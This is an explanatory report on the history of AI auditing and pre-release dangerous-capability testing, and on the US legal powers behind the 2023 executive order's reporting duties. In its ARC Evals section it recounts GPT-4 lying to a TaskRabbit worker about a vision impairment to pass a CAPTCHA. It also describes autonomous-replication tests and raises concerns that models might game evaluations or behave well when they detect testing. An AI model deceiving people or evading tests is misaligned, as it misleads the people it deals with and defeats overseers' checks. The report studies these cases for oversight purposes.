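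Inioluwa Deborah Raji then worked on audits done inside a company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out a framework for a developer's own auditors, who can see a system while colleagues are still building it but depend on the developer for their jobs. Raji later returned to outside audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), presented four months before ChatGPT's release, discussed how to design a system of third-party audits.

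### Model cards and GPT-2

A model card is a short document in which a developer reports its own tests of how well a model works, including for different groups of people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), formally published in 2019, proposed model cards as a standard that would let buyers compare models and help regulators decide what to ask. OpenAI later named them as an inspiration for the "system card" it published with GPT-4.

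OpenAI went further with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It had four versions, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse. It released the smallest at once and the largest nine months later. In between, it gave four outside groups access to the larger versions, some under a legal agreement that barred commercial use. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, listed what each was studying:

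- Cornell University, how easily the model's disinformation fooled people;
- the Middlebury Institute, how terrorists and extremists could use the model;
- the University of Oregon, bias in its writing;
- the University of Texas at Austin, whether software could detect its writing.

OpenAI also watched online forums, where it found some talk of misuse but little sign that anyone was attempting it. This helped persuade the company to release the largest model. Holding the model back would also have achieved less by then, because students had already built and published a similar one.

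### Auditors on paper

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that developers had good reasons to keep some information secret, such as customers' data, but could also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor could examine the secret information and tell everyone else whether the developer's claims were true. The report described several possible arrangements, including an auditor with government power to impose penalties. Since nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system, it recommended only that companies, officials and others set up a task force to study how to conduct audits and who should pay for them. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) repeated the case for auditors and noted that several other industries already used them.

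Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) made the boldest proposal, recommending audits while a developer released a model in stages. Because a developer that chooses its own testers can drop any who publish unflattering results, the Stanford group suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, help decide who got early access.

| Approach | Who tested | Could a bad result stop a release? |
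|---|---|---|
| Security red-teaming | The company's staff or contractors | Only if the company agreed |
| Bias audits | Independent researchers | No, the products were already on sale |
| Model cards | The developer | Only if the developer agreed |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI and its research partners | Yes, but OpenAI decided |
| Third-party audits proposed in 2020 | Independent auditors | Only if a government gave them that power |

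None of this work before 2022 tested whether a model could do something catastrophic.

### ARC Evals tests GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, started a team called ARC Evals in 2022 to look for that kind of danger. The team's leader, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, one of the people Altman had thanked for reading his 2015 post, was an adviser. The team concentrated on "autonomous replication", a model's ability to keep itself running on a rented server, earn money, buy more computing power and copy itself. ARC Evals thought it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage from a model that could do all this.

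OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, three months before it released ChatGPT. More than 50 people eventually took part, including some from ARC, with backgrounds including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that repeatedly prompted it for an action, carried out the action and returned the result. This let GPT-4 run code and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC then gave it tasks such as hiding its traces on a server, installing another language model and tricking a particular person into revealing a password.

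In the most famous test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 had a lot of help. Barnes explained in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, that it had no good way to use the internet, so a person acted as its web browser and followed its instructions on where to click. She thought this barely affected the conclusions because working browser tools were about to appear, and they soon did. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later collection of such stories, notes that a person also suggested some of the steps. The test is decent evidence that GPT-4 could invent a convincing lie when a task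 called for one, but weak evidence that it could have organised the whole scheme alone.

ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. This was the first well-known outside test for a catastrophic ability, and it took place before release. But ARC had no access to the version that OpenAI released in March 2023, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. It also could not fine-tune the model for the tasks, as a determined criminal with a stolen copy might. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the released version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge it reliably.

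### Twelve tasks

ARC Evals, which has since become a separate organisation called METR, also tested Anthropic's model Claude before its wide release. It later published a fuller account of its methods in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team built four "agents", each a model connected to tools. Three used GPT-4, one of them a pre-release version, and the fourth used Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to adapting a language model to handle longer texts.

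The tasks were deliberately easier than surviving in the real world. An agent that could replicate itself should have been able to do most or all of them, so one that failed most was probably far from being able to replicate. All four agents completed only the easiest tasks.

One task was to steal the Harvard login details of a student who had agreed to take part. Over more than a hundred steps, a GPT-4 agent searched the web and drafted a plausible invitation to a university event, but it had researched a different person with the same name. The agent also refused ten times to go on. Each time, a tester replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue, because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness.

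Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged that this proved little. The results applied only to the four agents they tested, and somebody else could build a better one from the same model. Fine-tuning might also help a great deal. They thought the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, such as those trained with 100 times as much effective compute, unless developers tested such models at intervals during training.

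### Model evaluation for extreme risks

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, 21 people from companies, universities and non-profits proposed a place in regulation for outside testing before release. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), dealt with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 21 included Whittlestone, Avin, Anderljung and Clark, who had all written about monitoring compute.

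"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. One would establish whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks, helping to make weapons or copying itself. The other would establish whether it was inclined to. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm when somebody misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own. Under that rule, a developer could not dismiss an alarming result by promising that its customers would use the model responsibly.

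The developer would test smaller models before a big training run, then test the new model at intervals during the run and again before release. Its own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would share this work. If the results were alarming, the developer should delay or pause training, or restrict or cancel the release. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators set a minimum time for testing before release. They also suggested that a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator once the system had matured.

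Barnes agreed that the first check should come before release. She said that using a powerful model inside a laboratory could be almost as risky as releasing it, so developers should have to pass a safety test before building a much larger model.

### The July commitments and the executive order

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before release. The tests would cover dangers including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, bias and a model's ability to copy itself, which ARC had studied. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety tests.

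The promise covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The same reasoning probably produced the threshold of 10^26 operations. The commitments did not set a standard test, a passing score or a penalty for breaking them.

Three months later, Section 4.2 of the executive order made reporting the results of red-team tests compulsory, but it dropped the call for independent testing and did not set a standard that models had to meet. Alstott's September proposal would have gone much further, with an independent assessment modelled on the review of rocket launches.

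The order's drafters almost certainly based their definition of AI red-teaming on one written in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The order defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had defined a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated red teams with an attacker's methods. The drafters could have found this definition in the paper itself or in the GPT-4 system card, where OpenAI had quoted it.

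### Were the tests good enough to stop a release?

A pass mark needs a trustworthy test, and the testers doubted that they had one. ARC Evals wrote on its website that its work was "early-stage and experimental" and that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative. Anderljung and colleagues described testing for dangerous abilities as mostly choosing a harmful behaviour and trying various ways to produce it. If the testers failed to produce it, the model might be harmless, or they might not have tried the right thing. Researchers took many months, for example, to discover how much step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-3.

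Even a long series of failures leaves room for doubt. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that its newer model had scored 0% on replication tasks in 100 trials. If these had been independent attempts at one task, a model with a true success rate of 3% would still have had about a 5% chance of failing every time:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

That would be a small risk if the model had only one chance, but somebody running thousands of copies could expect dozens of successes.

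Shevlane and colleagues also worried that people would trust tests too much. Developers might release a risky model because it had passed, or train models to do well on the tests without making them safer. They compared this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A future model might also behave well because it detected that it was being tested.

The testers dealt with this by leaving a margin for error. Barnes's team picked the most promising of several suggestions from the model, corrected some of its mistakes and gave it tools that did not yet exist. If the model still failed with this help, a more skilled user probably couldn't get it to succeed either. The tests only had to show that a model was well short of being dangerous, not measure the danger precisely. Barnes also wanted developers to predict how much better tools would improve their models, and to face more frequent tests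 if their predictions were too low.

This reply works well for a model like GPT-4, which failed at tasks much easier than the one people feared. A regulator could reasonably have approved its release on that evidence, after a check of the final version. The reply gets weaker as models improve, because a model that passes the easy tasks might or might not be dangerous. The developer would then need another argument, such as proof that the model reliably does what people want, and tests for that were even less advanced. Barnes suggested training a model to deceive people and then challenging a laboratory to remove the deception without seeing the model's hidden reasoning. That would test the laboratory's methods, but it would not show that any particular model was safe.

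The tests were still immature in 2023, so there was good reason not to write a permanent pass mark into law, but less reason to leave out independent testers, who could have reported their results without being able to stop a release.

### Government review and hired auditors in 2026

Three years later, in May 2026, the Trump administration returned to the idea and drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give federal agencies access to advanced models up to 90 days before release, according to Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft left open what would happen if officials found a model dangerous.

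Trump postponed the signing on 21 May. Musk and Zuckerberg were reportedly among those who had objected, while OpenAI supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In 2017, Musk had wanted regulators to make companies pause until they were convinced that it was safe to proceed. If the report is right, he now opposed even a voluntary review.

The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. This limit was a maximum, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum period for testing. Under the order, officials would also help choose "trusted partners" to get a model early, which resembles the Stanford group's idea of a neutral body for staged releases. But it stated that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting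 requirement", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball described the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

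The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Standards for the internal controls are due in January, so the auditors should be in place first.

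## Which existing legal powers did the executive order reuse?

Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to report to the government, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. A president can tell federal departments what to do, but can impose duties on private companies only with a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress. The order's drafters therefore had to base its reporting requirement on existing laws.

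Existing law favoured reporting over licensing, because several American laws let officials demand information from companies but none gave an agency the power to approve AI models in general. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviewed 11 groups of laws to see whether they could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI. Its short answer was "no", and it added that presidents should rarely create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress.

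The order's section on safety and security relied on at least three existing powers:

| Power | What the order used it for | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Reports from AI developers and owners of large clusters | Any person or company |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Reports and identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Parties to transactions that involve foreigners |
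| Conditions on federal research funding | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Organisations that take the money |

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, including powers to seize property and to cap wages and prices. Congress let four parts expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The remaining three let the president put government contracts ahead of other work, subsidise production, and use various general powers, including section 705.

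Section 705 lets the president gather information by requiring reports, making people keep records, inspecting premises and taking sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555). The information must be "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out the Act, but the president has discretion to decide what qualifies. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

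Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they start, and must make sure that no government agency already has adequate data. The second requirement was probably easy to meet, since no agency had been collecting figures on training runs.

Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small compared with the roughly $70 million a reportable training run might cost, but an executive would take the threat of prison more seriously. If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to answer and punish it for contempt.

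Companies can ask the government to keep their answers confidential. An official who wilfully publishes them anyway faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to report, unless the president has decided that secrecy would harm national defence. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but outsiders learn very little. Months after the Commerce Department began collecting reports from AI developers, the Institute for Law & AI noted that it had published no details of the requirements.

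### From surveys to continuing reports

Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed in 2012, had already delegated the section 705 power to the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, mostly uses the power to survey industries that matter to defence. One such study, of the supply chains behind information and communications technology, ended in February 2022. The bureau had last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994.

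These surveys are usually about production. In November 2026, for example, Commerce and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 organisations on what holds back 3D printing in the defence industry, including the cost and time of getting approval, according to Newsroom America.

Section 4.2 required AI developers to keep reporting for as long as the order lasted, whereas a normal survey shows officials the state of an industry at one moment. The reports also had to cover planned models and safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI considered a continuing duty unusual, and the unsigned licensing memo of 2023 had called this use of the Act "novel, though credible".

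Commerce's one-time survey in January 2024 was more conventional. The quarterly reports it proposed that September would have made the reporting duty permanent, as part of the bureau's existing industrial survey regulations. Most of what was legally new about the duty therefore depended on a rule that never took effect.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The cloud provisions began as a measure against hackers. A foreign attacker can rent American servers, use them to break into a network and disappear before investigators identify who rented them. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them.

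The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once a president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the act lets them investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or their citizens. According to the Institute for Law & AI, IEEPA was the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Obama declared the relevant emergency, over foreign cyberattacks, on 1 April 2015, and both Trump and Biden built on that declaration.

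The Biden administration added reports on foreign customers' training runs to this scheme in 2023. Cloud companies would also have to impose the same duty on foreign resellers, which rent American computing power and sell it to others.

Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents out part of a large American cluster, and a customer there plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. When the customer opens an account, the reseller has to check who the customer is and record details such as the customer's address, payment source and IP addresses. It then reports the training run to the American cloud company, which passes the report to the Commerce Department. If the reseller refuses to report, the cloud company must stop it from reselling the service.

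An American customer could rent the same machines without any of these checks, because IEEPA covers only transactions with a foreign connection. The 2015 emergency also explains why this part of the order covered models that could help with cyberattacks but did not mention biological weapons. Omitting them would have mattered little at first, because the default test depended only on computing power.

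Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule combined the training reports with the older plan for identity checks, under which every American cloud company would write and follow its own "Customer Identification Program". By then the scheme also had to deal with Chinese companies renting the chips that export controls stopped them from buying. At a House hearing in December 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, called this a glaring loophole and mentioned cloud services in Singapore (the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024)). The new reports would have shown officials who was using the loophole, but would not have closed it by themselves.

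### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The cloud provisions attracted much less criticism than the reports required of developers, even though only the cloud provisions depended on an emergency. At the same hearing, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said that Biden had invoked "extraordinary emergency powers" under the Defense Production Act, but section 705 of that act does not require an emergency.

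Some Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and technology lobbyists questioned whether the reporting duty was legal. They argued that the Defense Production Act covers production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both arguments legally dubious. Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", so the government can now use the Act to prepare for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. The argument about restriction also applies poorly to section 4.2, which did not restrict training or release.

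A better objection is based on the wording of section 705, which lets the president collect information to administer the Defense Production Act. The Act mainly helps the government secure supplies. A company's plans for training a model are fairly closely related to that purpose, and so are its precautions against theft, since the armed forces might come to rely on the model. It is harder to see why officials who manage industrial supplies need to know whether a model can copy itself.

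The drafters seem to have anticipated this. They described the reports' aim as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", treating safety as a quality of the thing supplied. That stretches the idea of supply a long way, but a court might well have accepted it because section 705 leaves the president so much discretion.

Critics could also cite a Republican president, George H.W. Bush. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of the Americans who owned and worked in them. The Institute for Law & AI took this as a sign that Biden's use of the section was aggressive by historical standards. But Bush was objecting to ordinary industrial surveys, which Congress expressly approved 11 years later. His objection has little bearing on the features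 that set section 4.2 apart, such as the continuing duty and the safety tests.

A broad definition of national defence helps the order's defenders in court, but it also worries many of the Act's critics. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties now use the Act as a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration used it to put $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). If a pipeline counts as national defence, reports on models that might help people build weapons surely do too, but a definition that broad does little to restrain a president.

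People who liked the order still thought it needed support from Congress. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Mace's subcommittee that the executive branch could not achieve its aims alone. He opposed licensing but wanted mandatory reporting of harm that AI had already caused, as with medical devices. Kate Goodloe of BSA, a trade group for software companies, said that the effects of the reporting and cloud duties would depend on how officials carried them out.

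No court had ruled on section 4.2 when Trump revoked the order, and nobody had sued over the section by the time the Institute for Law & AI published its survey.

### Other powers the White House could have used

The Institute for Law & AI sorted the alternatives by whether they could control AI hardware, "creation" or "proliferation". The unsigned licensing memo had used the same three names for its stages, so the two documents may well share an origin.

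Export control was the nearest thing to an existing licensing system. Commerce already required licences to export more than 3,000 kinds of items, at least to some countries, and could have added the weights of dangerous models to the list. An "export" can include posting unpublished data on the internet or showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States, so a company might have needed a licence before some of its own employees could work on a model. Officials can also act quickly. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the chip rules came out, they sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for certain chips, effective immediately.

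The main weakness of export controls is that they generally exempt software that anyone may freely download, so they would have done little about open models. A rule against publishing weights could also have violated the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. The government might have had a better case with model weights, because people cannot read them and they only tell a computer what to do. It did not test the idea in 2023, and first applied export controls to an AI model in 2026.

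Another part of the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate scarce materials. In theory, Commerce could have used it to reserve AI chips for developers that met safety conditions, which would have been a partial licensing system. No president has allocated materials this way since the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the related power over contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict production. The objection that the Act is meant for production would have been much stronger against reserving chips than it was against the reporting requirement.

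The government could also have used its power as a customer. Courts usually let a president attach conditions to federal contracts if the conditions are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing. Contracts for refrigerators and air conditioners already include clauses on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A similar clause could have barred contractors from releasing a large model until somebody had reviewed it. A developer could have avoided the condition by giving up government work, unless the clause also barred contractors from doing business with that developer. The Institute for Law & AI thought that courts would probably accept even this broader clause.

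The order did use funding conditions for synthetic DNA. Organisations that receive federal money for life-sciences research would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, so that nobody could easily order the ingredients of a biological weapon. Funding conditions suit this field because many customers depend on federal grants. They would have suited AI less well, because private companies were paying for the largest training runs.

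The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has a power similar to the one in section 705. It can make companies hand over confidential information for a study of their industry without accusing them of anything. But the order's instructions to federal agencies did not apply to independent regulators such as the FTC. The commission can also sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and some of its settlements have forced companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. It could have acted against careless developers one at a time this way, though commentators thought consumer law was an "awkward tool" for dealing with weapons.

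Some other possibilities were more far-fetched. The government might have sued to block a model's release under the law against biological weapons, but it would have had to persuade a judge that the developer was *knowingly* helping someone make such a weapon. It might also have argued that a model able to work out nuclear secrets fell under the permit system for atomic weapons data.

Section 705 was the most practical choice for a government that mainly wanted information. It was the only option that covered companies with no federal funding or exports and also had Commerce staff who already sent out compulsory surveys.

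### What happened to the rules and the Act

Commerce had not finalised either the reporting rule or the cloud rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Relying on old laws had let the department start collecting reports within three months, but it also let the next president end the reporting duty without Congress. A new reporting law would have taken longer to pass and been much harder to remove.

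The revocation removed the order that had required the quarterly reports, along with the president's instruction for Commerce to collect reports on foreign cloud customers' training runs. Trump left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so Commerce still had a basis for making cloud companies check who their foreign customers were.

Section 705 itself was unchanged, and another president could use it for AI again as long as the Act remains in force. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but let it lapse in October 2025. A law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and a defence law in December extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap budget law then extended it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional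 Record, 2026).

A longer extension has support from both parties. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act until September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would limit when presidents can put government contracts first and add more about public health to the definition of national defence. The research service lists no new duty for AI developers among the bill's main changes.

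If the Act lapses again, it will be unclear whether section 705 still applies. Its text allows the president to keep demanding information for two years after the Act ends, but Congress did not include the section among the few provisions exempt from the expiry date. A company that received a demand during those two years would therefore have grounds to challenge it in court.
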